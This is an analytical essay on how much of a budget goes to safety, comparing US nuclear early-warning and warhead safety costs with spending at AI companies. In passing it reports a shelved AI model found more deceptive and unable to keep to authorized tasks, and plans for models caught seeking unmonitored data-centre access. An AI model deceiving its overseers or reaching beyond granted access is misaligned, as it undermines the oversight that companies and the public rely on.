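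The alarm may have nearly reached President Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, on a night call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski first heard that 250 missiles were on their way, then 2,200. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, during the next major alarm.

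That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m., when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. The number soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and a flying command post in the Pacific later took off. The alert lasted about half an hour. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred and the crews started their engines again.

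Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed nothing wrong, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

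Officers quickly decided that the June warnings were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. They were less sure that the same officers could have recognised a real attack if a burst of false data had come first.

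Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, was more worried, because commanders might have taken more dangerous steps if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thought that officials blamed a cheap chip or one person's mistake to avoid admitting deeper faults in the system.

### What the repairs cost

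After the 1979 alarm, NORAD set up a separate site for testing software so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) put the site's cost at $16 million. NORAD also needed the site to finish a new computer system that was running years late, so even this cost, the clearest example of safety spending in the record, was only partly for safety.

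GAO gives no price for the repairs that followed the June alarms. The main ones were:

- software to check that each message left NORAD unchanged
- a screen that showed NORAD's staff what they were sending
- a new format for test messages, with no space for a number of missiles
- an instruction to the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors.

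The duty officer had previously alerted the crews at any sign of attack. The new instruction to check first cost almost nothing, but checking took time, and submarine-launched missiles might have left the bombers only minutes to escape. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the same conflict to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). He wanted to prevent irreversible action based on inconclusive data, but also to make sure that repeated false alarms did not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

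The computer system had gone $80–100 million over budget, five or six times the price of the test site. GAO blamed divided management and an order to use standard military computers that were not powerful enough for the job. If an analyst counted all early-warning spending as safety, both this overrun and the cost of the equipment that contained the faulty chip would raise the safety share.

Excluding early warning altogether would also be wrong, because the radars and satellites showed that no attack was under way. The government bought them largely to detect a real attack, but to do that they also had to show when there was none.

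People did much of the work of ruling out an attack. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 78 about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 of the more serious kind. The system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so it also picked up many harmless events. A less sensitive system would have needed fewer staff to sort through them, but it might have missed an attack.

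GAO told Congress in its September 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false warnings had continued after the repairs. NORAD's command centre still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, although GAO had pressed for better power since before the alarms.

Whether early warning makes a country safer also depends on its plans for war. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American planners adopted the option of launching missiles while an attack was on its way. Under such a plan, a false warning could lead to a nuclear strike. The danger is much smaller if a country intends to wait until weapons have exploded on its territory, though it could spend the same amount on radars and satellites under either plan.

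### New missile-warning satellites

The Space Force plans to add many warning satellites in low and medium orbits. These plans helped raise CBO's ten-year cost estimate for early warning from $58 billion in 2023 to $78 billion in 2025. The low-orbit satellites also track missiles in flight to help missile defences intercept them, so CBO counts only half of their cost as spending on nuclear forces.

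Missile defence adds a third purpose to retaliation and safety. Suppose the Space Force spends $10 billion on low-orbit satellites. CBO would count $5 billion as nuclear. If an analyst counted half of that as safety, the safety figure would be $2.5 billion, a quarter of the total cost. An analyst who ignored missile defence and split the full $10 billion evenly between retaliation and safety would get $5 billion.

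The new satellites could prevent some false alarms by letting operators compare readings from several of them when a sensor mistakes a harmless event for a launch. In October 1979, for instance, a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and a missile attack was reported. But more satellites would not have prevented the faults of June 1980, which arose downstream of the sensors. The Space Force would presumably want most of these satellites even if false alarms were not a concern. Counting their full cost as safety spending would make a programme for detecting and tracking missiles look like a large new investment in safety.

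### How to divide a joint cost

CBO uses several rules to divide costs between nuclear and other missions. In 2013 it counted the full cost of the communications satellites best able to survive a nuclear war, and none of the cost of less protected ones. It counted a quarter of the cost of B-52s because it estimated that about a quarter of them were assigned to nuclear missions at any time. It counts half the cost of low-orbit satellites, but has no similar estimate to support that share.

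Dividing costs between safety and other purposes by use works reasonably well for bombers, but it fails for early warning. Neither the United States nor Canada has ever come under missile attack, so the warning system has spent its whole working life confirming that no attack was under way. Dividing by use would therefore count nearly all of its cost as safety, even though the system is partly for retaliation.

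Analysts who want to divide NC3 between safety and retaliation have four main choices:

- **All.** They can count the full cost as safety, because the safety function needs the whole system. CBO's own language might seem to support this. CBO's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* describes these systems as enabling the "safe and secure operation" of nuclear forces. But someone studying retaliation could count the full cost as well, and the two totals would then add up to twice what the government spent.
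- **None.** They can leave the system out, because the government would have bought it anyway. This ignores any extra money that went into preventing mistakes.
- **Half.** They can split the cost equally, which is simple and avoids double counting but has no evidence behind it.
- **The safety function alone.** They can estimate what that function costs, but this can mean two different things. The extra cost is what the government would save by dropping the safety function and keeping the rest. The stand-alone cost is what it would pay for a system that did nothing else.

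Suppose an early-warning network designed only to support retaliation would cost $6.0 billion a year, and one designed only to rule out false alarms would cost $4.0 billion. Both figures are invented, since no public estimate exists. The extra cost of safety in 2025 would then be the $6.7 billion for early warning minus $6.0 billion, or $0.7 billion.

| Rule | Counted as safety | Share of the $65.9 billion nuclear budget |
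|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| Extra cost of safety | $0.7 billion | 1.1% |
| Half | $3.35 billion | 5.1% |
| Stand-alone cost of safety | $4.0 billion | 6.1% |
| All | $6.7 billion | 10.2% |

The extra cost of safety probably understates what safety depends on, because it leaves out all the shared equipment, which the stand-alone cost includes in full. A compromise is to give each purpose its own extra cost and split the rest equally. The extra costs are $0.7 billion for safety and $2.7 billion for retaliation, which leaves $3.3 billion to split. Safety's total would then be $2.35 billion, or 3.6 percent of the nuclear budget.

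The extra cost of safety is the best of these measures for showing what a government gave up for safety. It matches the incremental-cost method for new warheads, and it would exclude the overrun on NORAD's computers unless safety requirements had caused it. It is also the hardest to find, because CBO publishes what the Pentagon plans to spend on warning, but nobody publishes what a system worse at recognising false alarms would cost.

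Without that price, it is most honest to report NC3 separately and give both extremes. NC3 adds between zero and 21 percentage points to the safety share of the 2025 nuclear budget, depending on how much of it is counted as safety. Counting half would add 10.7 points, but that figure would look much more precise than it is. The four safety lines in the regular 2026 warhead budget, which cover guards, convoys, plant safety and protection against tampering, came to about $2.0 billion, equal to 3 percent of the 2025 nuclear budget. The decision about NC3 can therefore change the result by up to seven times as much as those four lines combined.

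## What AI companies spend on safety

No leading AI company appears to publish what it spends on safety. Outsiders have instead counted safety staff, job advertisements and research papers. Proposals for a minimum level of safety work have defined it as a share of computing power or research budgets. Each measure has a different denominator, so a company could do well on one and badly on another.

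### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the fullest public accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed this prospectus on 26 October for its first public sale of shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' profits against a wider public purpose, and it stresses its commitment to AI safety on the cover of the prospectus. But none of the cost figures that reporters drew from the filing is for safety.

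The largest cost is computing power, usually called compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), so its total operating costs were about $17.0 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 53 percent. That spending covers safety experiments, training new models and answering customers' requests, and the published figures don't separate them.

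These totals go out of date within months. Anthropic's costs in the first half were about $14.7 billion, excluding employees' shares and charitable donations. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted profit margin of 11 percent, which implies costs of about $15 billion in that quarter alone. A safety team costing a steady $150 million a quarter would have fallen from 2 percent of costs in the first half to 1 percent in the third quarter.

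Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed only a confidential draft for its share sale, which now looks likely next year. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes full accounts but reports research and development as one sum for the whole group, which does much besides AI.

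### Counting safety staff

The best-known estimate of the safety share comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column published in March. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. She called her count "a rough estimate".

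Mentat points out that the count has no definition of a safety role, so it could cover jobs as different as studying deception in models, testing whether they will give bomb-making instructions, moderating content and advising on policy. The average also hides large differences between companies. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson used the same figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have about 170 between them.

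*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a narrower count and lists 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. It includes only people who work full-time on technical safety research, and it estimates their number partly from what each company publishes. The count therefore leaves out staff who spend only part of their time on safety, and it could easily be too low for companies that were hiring quickly. But hiring alone is unlikely to explain why the broader count for OpenAI is 13 times as large. Most of the gap probably comes from what each count includes.

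The narrow group can also shrink while the broad one grows. A former researcher said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the risks of highly capable future systems had left by August 2024. If the company had replaced them with content moderators, a broad count would not have changed.

Staff numbers are also a poor guide to spending. OpenAI has advertised a job for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). At that rate, 200 safety staff would cost $59–89 million a year, or 0.1–0.2 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute. The true share of spending must be higher, because the calculation leaves out the staff's shares in the company and the compute they use. Safety's share of compute would be about the same as its share of staff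 if safety staff used as much per person as everyone else, but outsiders don't know whether they use more or less.

Job advertisements are more recent, but they show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined openings at the main AI companies in early March. At Anthropic, 12 percent of openings were for research of any kind and 31 percent were for sales and related jobs. At OpenAI, the shares were 7 and 28 percent. They did not count safety research separately, so its share was presumably smaller than the research total. They warn that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none.

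*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis of job listings from May 2026, has a separate category for "trust and safety" and counts 58 such openings at OpenAI. Its percentages for other categories imply a total of roughly 670 openings at the company, so trust and safety made up nearly 9 percent. Trust and safety usually includes work against fraud, spam and abusive content, which matters to any large website. The analysis is a weak source, but its figure shows how a company with very few alignment researchers could still report a fairly high safety share.

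A better count should now be possible because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November. Researchers could sort those postings by type of safety work and track how the mix changes. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, a simpler 2025 analysis by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI than a year earlier and more at Google DeepMind.

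### Counting published research

Another approach is to look at what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A Google language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, making models more capable, or something else. The study classified each title as safety or not, whichever was more likely, and fitted a trend for each company.

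The study presents its results as curves with wide margins of error, not as a single percentage for each company. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's safety share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's had fallen steadily. Anthropic's decline surprised the author, since the company has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

One reason to doubt that result is that Anthropic publishes many of its safety articles only on a separate alignment website, which the study did not search. If 30 of the 86 posts (35 percent) were about safety, adding 15 articles from the other site would raise the share to 45 percent (45 of 101). The share could also have fallen because Anthropic's product teams started to publish more, as the author acknowledges.

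The comparison between companies is weaker still. A company chooses what to put on its blog, while an index of papers includes much more routine work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with chatbots, which lowers its safety share. All three companies keep most of their best methods for improving models secret but have less reason to hide safety research, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

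The study also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, much as a count of nuclear safety tests treats a tiny explosion the same as a huge one. Its author considers this the study's biggest flaw.

### Four kinds of safety work

AI companies do at least four kinds of work that could count as safety, so the share of their spending that goes to safety depends on how many of these an analyst includes.

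The narrowest group is alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability research, which examines how models work inside. Even this spending serves more than safety, since it also helps Anthropic recruit. According to Nolan, the company warned investors that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they lost faith in it.

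Companies also spend money on testing and misuse filters. Before releasing a model, testers check whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. After release, filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Filters can be expensive because they run on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, reported that an early set of filters increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7 percent.

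The third group is the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its filters. Security also protects the company's most valuable trade secret, so any company would pay for much of it even if its models were harmless.

The last group is training that makes models both safer and more useful. The classic example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The trained models also produced less toxic text when told to be respectful.

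For the largest model, this training took about 1.6 percent as much computing as the original training of GPT-3, so counting all of it as safety would not have changed the safety share much. Companies now spend far more on the later stages of training, where they also teach models to write code and solve math problems. Like early-warning radars, this training serves both safety and other purposes, so how much of its cost to count as safety is a matter of convention.

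No company publishes a breakdown like this, so the table uses a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year. It spends $2 billion on answering customers, and its filters cost 20 percent of that amount, or $400 million. Its testing costs $100 million.

| Group added | Cost ($ million) | Running total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 200 | 200 | 2% |
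| Testing and misuse filters | 500 | 700 | 7% |
| Security of model weights | 200 | 900 | 9% |
| Training that makes models safer and more useful | 1,500 | 2,400 | 24% |

The company could therefore report a safety share of 2 percent or 24 percent for the same work. Counting half of the last group would give 16.5 percent.

A high share can also be a sign of waste. Suppose the company's engineers cut the cost of running its filters from 20 percent of the cost of answering customers to 1 percent, while protecting users just as well. The filters would then cost $20 million, and the safety share without the last group would fall from 9 to 5.4 percent. The company could spend the $380 million it saved on more safety research or on a larger model.

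### Promises of a fixed share

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a project to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the project over those four years.

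Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* reported that the company had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Its sources were unnamed, but their account fits what Leike said publicly.

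Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety would have received less compute than the 20 percent figure suggests, because that figure applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. If its computing power had grown at the same rate, a fixed annual amount equal to 20 percent of its compute in the first year would have been 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth, or 2 percent over the four years. A promise of 20 percent of each year's compute would have given safety ten times as much.

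The most prominent outside proposal is larger. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

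The one-third applies to research and development spending, which is less than a company's total costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. A third of that would have been about $1.7 billion, before counting salaries. If research made up half of a company's costs, one-third of the research budget would be about 17 percent of total costs.

Bengio and his co-authors had a broad range of work in mind, including research on making models honest and reliable, understanding how they work, and testing them for dangerous abilities. A company could use that breadth to meet the target without changing what it does. If the invented company in the table spent $5 billion of its $10 billion on research, its alignment and interpretability work would be 4 percent of the research budget. Counting the $100 million for testing and the $1.5 billion for joint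 training as well would bring the share to 36 percent, above the target. A rule that required one-third would need a strict definition of safety and somebody outside the company to check the accounts.

More recent laws and proposals mostly avoid the problem by requiring specific actions. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it sets no minimum for spending. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tougher federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Accountants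 could record spending on the evaluators and tests, but much of what a company lost by waiting would be time.

### Paying with time

Two companies accepted delays for safety in the autumn of 2026. One was OpenAI, which in September shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

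The decision must have been expensive, but OpenAI has given no figure. The company lost about a month and a half of whatever extra sales the model would have brought in, and customers may have gone to competitors. It also lost some of what it had spent developing the model, though perhaps not most of it. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research, much of which would still be useful for the next model.

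On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this and that smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its prospectus, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, attributes that delay to work on protecting the model's weights from theft. It is unclear whether Amodei's announcement and the prospectus refer to the same delay.

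A rough calculation suggests how large such a cost could be. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $4.6 billion every six weeks. If it had set aside a tenth of that for the new model and the machines stood idle, a six-week delay would waste about $460 million, at least five times the estimated annual base pay of OpenAI's whole safety staff.

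Anthropic could not easily save money during the delay by cancelling computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and must pay 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. But it could use the capacity to serve customers or run other experiments, and then the delay might cost very little. Whether the capacity was idle or reused, the money would appear in Anthropic's accounts as ordinary spending on compute.

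The cost of a delay is also a poor guide to how much it improves safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic uses the time to improve its security and training, and whether it does so matters more than how many weeks the delay lasts.

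In October Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He took the prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November announcement is some evidence against this because Anthropic acted alone, but six weeks is a modest sacrifice for a company growing so quickly.

A safety budget would also leave out the revenue a company loses by turning customers away. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be $0.8–1.1 billion. Not every violation is dangerous, and some of these customers might have followed the rules if Anthropic had warned them. But if the company had caught them all at the start and cut them off, then at the upper end of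 that range it would have lost more in six months than the invented company in the table spends in a year on alignment research, testing, filters and security combined.

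## Does the nuclear share carry over to AI?

Safety shares in the American nuclear cases range from about 0.1 percent to almost 50 percent. The table lists the main ones and the best-known figure for AI companies.

| Case | Counted as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1945–1992 | Detonations mainly for safety | All American detonations | 7.7% |
| Nuclear tests, autumn 1958 | Detonations mainly for safety | The last series before the moratorium | 49% |
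| Coded locks for NATO, 1963 | One year's expected spending on locks | Strategic nuclear forces | 0.12% |
| Safer Trident missiles, 1994 estimate (never bought) | Safer propellant, safer explosive or both | The whole Trident programme | 1.2–3.3% |
| Military guards, 2021 | Estimated cost of security forces | The Pentagon's nuclear spending in 2014 | 4–5% |
| W87-1 warhead, 2018 estimate | Insensitive explosive and enhanced features | The warhead programme | about 13% |
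| Warhead budget, 2027 request | Guards, convoys, plant safety, protection against tampering | Weapons Activities | 8.1% |
| Command, control and early warning, 2025 | None of it or all of it | All nuclear forces | 0–21% |
| Four AI companies, early 2026 | Full-time safety staff | All employees | 3.4% |

Anthropic also estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

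Research uses only part of Anthropic's compute. If that part was about 60 percent, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, safety got about 3.6 percent of the total. Compute and infrastructure made up 53 percent of the company's operating costs in the first half of 2026, so safety compute would have been about 2 percent of operating costs, not counting salaries. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share doesn't measure the whole effort.

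### Nobody aimed at a ratio

Different people and institutions made the nuclear safety decisions. The weapons laboratories chose to run the 1958 safety tests with a testing moratorium weeks away, and President Kennedy chose the coded locks. The Navy, backed by the Pentagon and the Energy Department, kept the old explosive in its Trident warhead. Agency rules and a presidential directive required safety features in the W87-1.

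They each faced a hazard and asked whether a fix was available and worth the trouble. None of them set out to spend a particular share of a budget on safety, and the percentages were calculated afterwards. The 10 percent that Defence Secretary Hagel announced in 2014 was an increase in the Pentagon's whole nuclear budget rather than a share set aside for safety.

The best-known AI proposals start with a share of resources rather than a priced list of the work to be done. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured, and Bengio and his co-authors asked for a third of research budgets.

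The cases also differ in whether engineers designed safety in or added it later. Adding it later can cost far more, as the estimates for insensitive explosive in the W88 and the W87-1 suggest. A high safety share can therefore mean that a programme added safety late.

Some of the most effective changes, such as ending airborne alerts, barely show up in any of these shares. A programme that made many such changes could be fairly safe even with a low safety share.

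### The benchmark argument

The case for using the nuclear share as a benchmark for AI would go roughly like this:

1. Analysts can measure the share of nuclear weapons spending that went to safety.
2. That share reflects a considered judgement about how much safety was worth buying.
3. The result was acceptable, because no American weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion and nobody has fired one without authority.
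4. AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for the comparison to hold.
5. AI companies should therefore spend at least the same share on safety.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument. The closest is *If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment*, a LessWrong forum post that compares spending on alignment with the whole military budget. One commenter objected that governments know how to buy military strength but nobody knows how to buy AI safety. Someone replied that a country that learned its enemies were building drones able to destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers would presumably not cut its defence budget just because it was unsure what to buy. The discussion is about military spending in general, not the part of the budget that keeps weapons safe.

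#### Can anyone measure the share?

Safety's share of the 2027 warhead budget alone ranges from 0.4 to 23.9 percent, depending on which budget lines count as safety. Its share of the wider nuclear budget is harder to calculate because the United States has never tracked that budget comprehensively, as the Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out. The government has also classified the Drell panel's findings on individual weapons and part of the case against refurbishing the W78, and most other nuclear states publish much less than the United States does.

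A defender of the benchmark can answer that analysts only have to pick one definition and keep to it. Under the Energy Department's definition, surety makes up roughly 7 to 10 percent of the 2027 request, which is precise enough for a rough guide.

But most of that figure is for guards and convoys, which account for 6.9 percent of the request. Plant safety and protection against tampering account for only 1.2 percent. An AI company that spent $10 billion a year in the same proportions would put $690 million into physical and computer security and $120 million into other safety work. The hypothetical company in the previous section spends $200 million on protecting its model weights and $700 million on alignment research, testing and filters. That is far below the benchmark for security and nearly six times the benchmark for other safety work, so the benchmark does not support calls for more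 alignment research.

#### Was the share a considered judgement?

Officials who reviewed the nuclear programme often thought it gave safety too little weight. The 1985 presidential task group criticised the long delay in refitting older weapons, and the Drell panel wanted safety to come first but declined to say how much safety was enough.

A share that nobody chose can still reflect judgement. Few families decide what percentage of their income to spend on food, yet the percentage partly reflects what they need and can afford. Similarly, thousands of decisions about range, weight and handling rules add up to a rough valuation of safety.

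The armed services made many of the decisions behind the nuclear share, and they were not well placed to weigh safety fairly against a weapon's power and range. The share therefore reflects who had influence as well as what safety was worth.

Safety did not always lose out to other priorities, so the actual share is not necessarily a sound minimum. In 2014 Welch and Harvey concluded that the Air Force was inspecting its units so much that the inspections added to the risk.

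#### Was the result good, or lucky?

By Wolfgang's count, the United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That is too few accidents to show much about how safe the weapons were. If each accident had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been 52 percent (0.98^32).

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record rules out only chances above about 9 percent per accident. The government's current limit is one in a million, so the record is compatible with a risk about 90,000 times the limit. This calculation treats the accidents as independent and equally dangerous, which they were not, but a more careful one would still rely on only 32 cases.

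Engineering tests are better evidence of warhead safety than the accident record. Engineers tested one-point safety directly, then studied how switches and explosives behave in fires and crashes. The results suggest that modern warheads are much safer than 32 accidents could show. However, they also led the Drell panel to conclude in 1990 that some warheads had been more dangerous than anyone believed, so the absence of an accidental nuclear detonation was probably partly luck.

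Whether the outcome was acceptable also depends on what counts as failure. Palomares and Thule were serious radioactive accidents, and in 2007 six warheads went missing for about 36 hours.

#### Is AI similar enough?

One difference is ownership. The US government paid for its weapons, chose the precautions and answered to voters for accidents. An AI company keeps the revenue it earns by moving fast, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones described the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that the race will continue whether or not it slows down, and that it may be more careful than its rivals, so it keeps racing.

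The comparison still has value despite this. If companies have good reasons to underspend, their own choices are a poor guide, so a figure from outside the industry is more useful. Nuclear weapons designers were also in a race.

Private ownership is a bigger problem for the denominator, because an AI company's costs rise when it sells more, whereas a nuclear arsenal has no customers. If safety spending had to be a fixed share of total costs, the company would have to increase it when sales rose, even if it had not trained a new model. That makes sense for misuse filters, which run on every conversation, but much less for research into how models work, which would be better measured as a share of research spending.

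More fundamentally, people understand nuclear failures better than AI failures. Nuclear engineers could state exactly what they wanted to prevent and build independent barriers against it. A warhead design also stays roughly the same for decades, while an AI company may have a new, more capable system within months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) says companies may need contingency plans for a training run that turns out more capable than expected and for models caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre.

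Nuclear engineers did not always understand their failures either. In autumn 1958, when they were still puzzled by failed tests, about 49 percent of the laboratories' tests were for safety. If AI is at a similar stage today, the relevant share is closer to that figure than to 8.1 percent. This is the most persuasive version of the comparison, but it relies on seven weeks of testing before a deadline, and it measures tests instead of money.

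Most of these differences suggest that AI is the more worrying technology, which seems to support the words "at least" in the conclusion. But a larger danger doesn't necessarily call for spending a larger share of the budget on safety.

### Spending that does not depend on the budget

A simple model shows why. Let s be safety spending and A the expected loss without any, both in billions of dollars. For example, a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster would make A equal to 100. Suppose spending s reduces the expected loss to A·exp(−ks), where k measures how effective each billion is. With k = 1, every billion cuts the remaining expected loss by 63 percent.

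The best level of spending makes the total of spending and expected loss as small as possible:

s + A·exp(−ks)

The total stops falling when one more dollar of safety prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when kA·exp(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives

s* = ln(kA)/k

as long as kA is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the best amount is zero.

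The formula does not include the developer's total budget, B. With A = 100 and k = 1, the best amount to spend is $4.6 billion, whether the developer has $50 billion or $500 billion. The table shows how the share changes when the budget grows tenfold, with and without accompanying changes in A and k.

| Budget B ($ billion) | Expected loss A ($ billion) | Effectiveness k | Best spending s* ($ billion) | Safety share |
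|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 9.2% |
| 500 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 1.4% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.1 | 23.0 | 4.6% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 46.1 | 9.2% |

The share stays the same only in the last row, where the loss grows in proportion to the budget and the effectiveness of each billion falls by the same factor. Making the disaster ten times as bad raises the best level of spending by only half, because when spending is effective, removing most of a large loss costs little more than removing most of a small one.

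If A stays at 100, the best level of spending rises as effectiveness (k) falls, until it reaches about $37 billion at k = 0.027. Below that value of k, it drops quickly, reaching zero at k = 0.01. So the commenter's claim that nobody knows how to buy AI safety may be a reason to spend more or to spend nothing, depending on how ineffective the spending is.

#### Do the two conditions hold for AI?

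The expected loss could well grow with the budget, since bigger budgets train more capable models, which can do more damage. But much of an AI company's spending goes to serving the same model to more people, which creates more opportunities to misuse it but doesn't make it better at escaping control. The loss from a disaster also has an upper limit, which is the death of everyone. Once a company could cause that, further growth could raise only its probability.

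Whether the second condition holds depends on the kind of safety work. Filters and guards meet it fairly well, since twice as many conversations need roughly twice as much filtering, and twice as many sites need more guards. Research meets it poorly, because a company that discovers how to detect deception in a model can use the method on every copy. But some safety experiments have to run on the largest models and get more expensive as those models grow. The AI Futures Project expects some research programmes to need large amounts of compute, while Anthropic says that safety research generally needs less than frontier training.

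The share of the warhead budget spent on guards has fallen since 2008. If the share changed that much within one programme, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a different technology such as AI.

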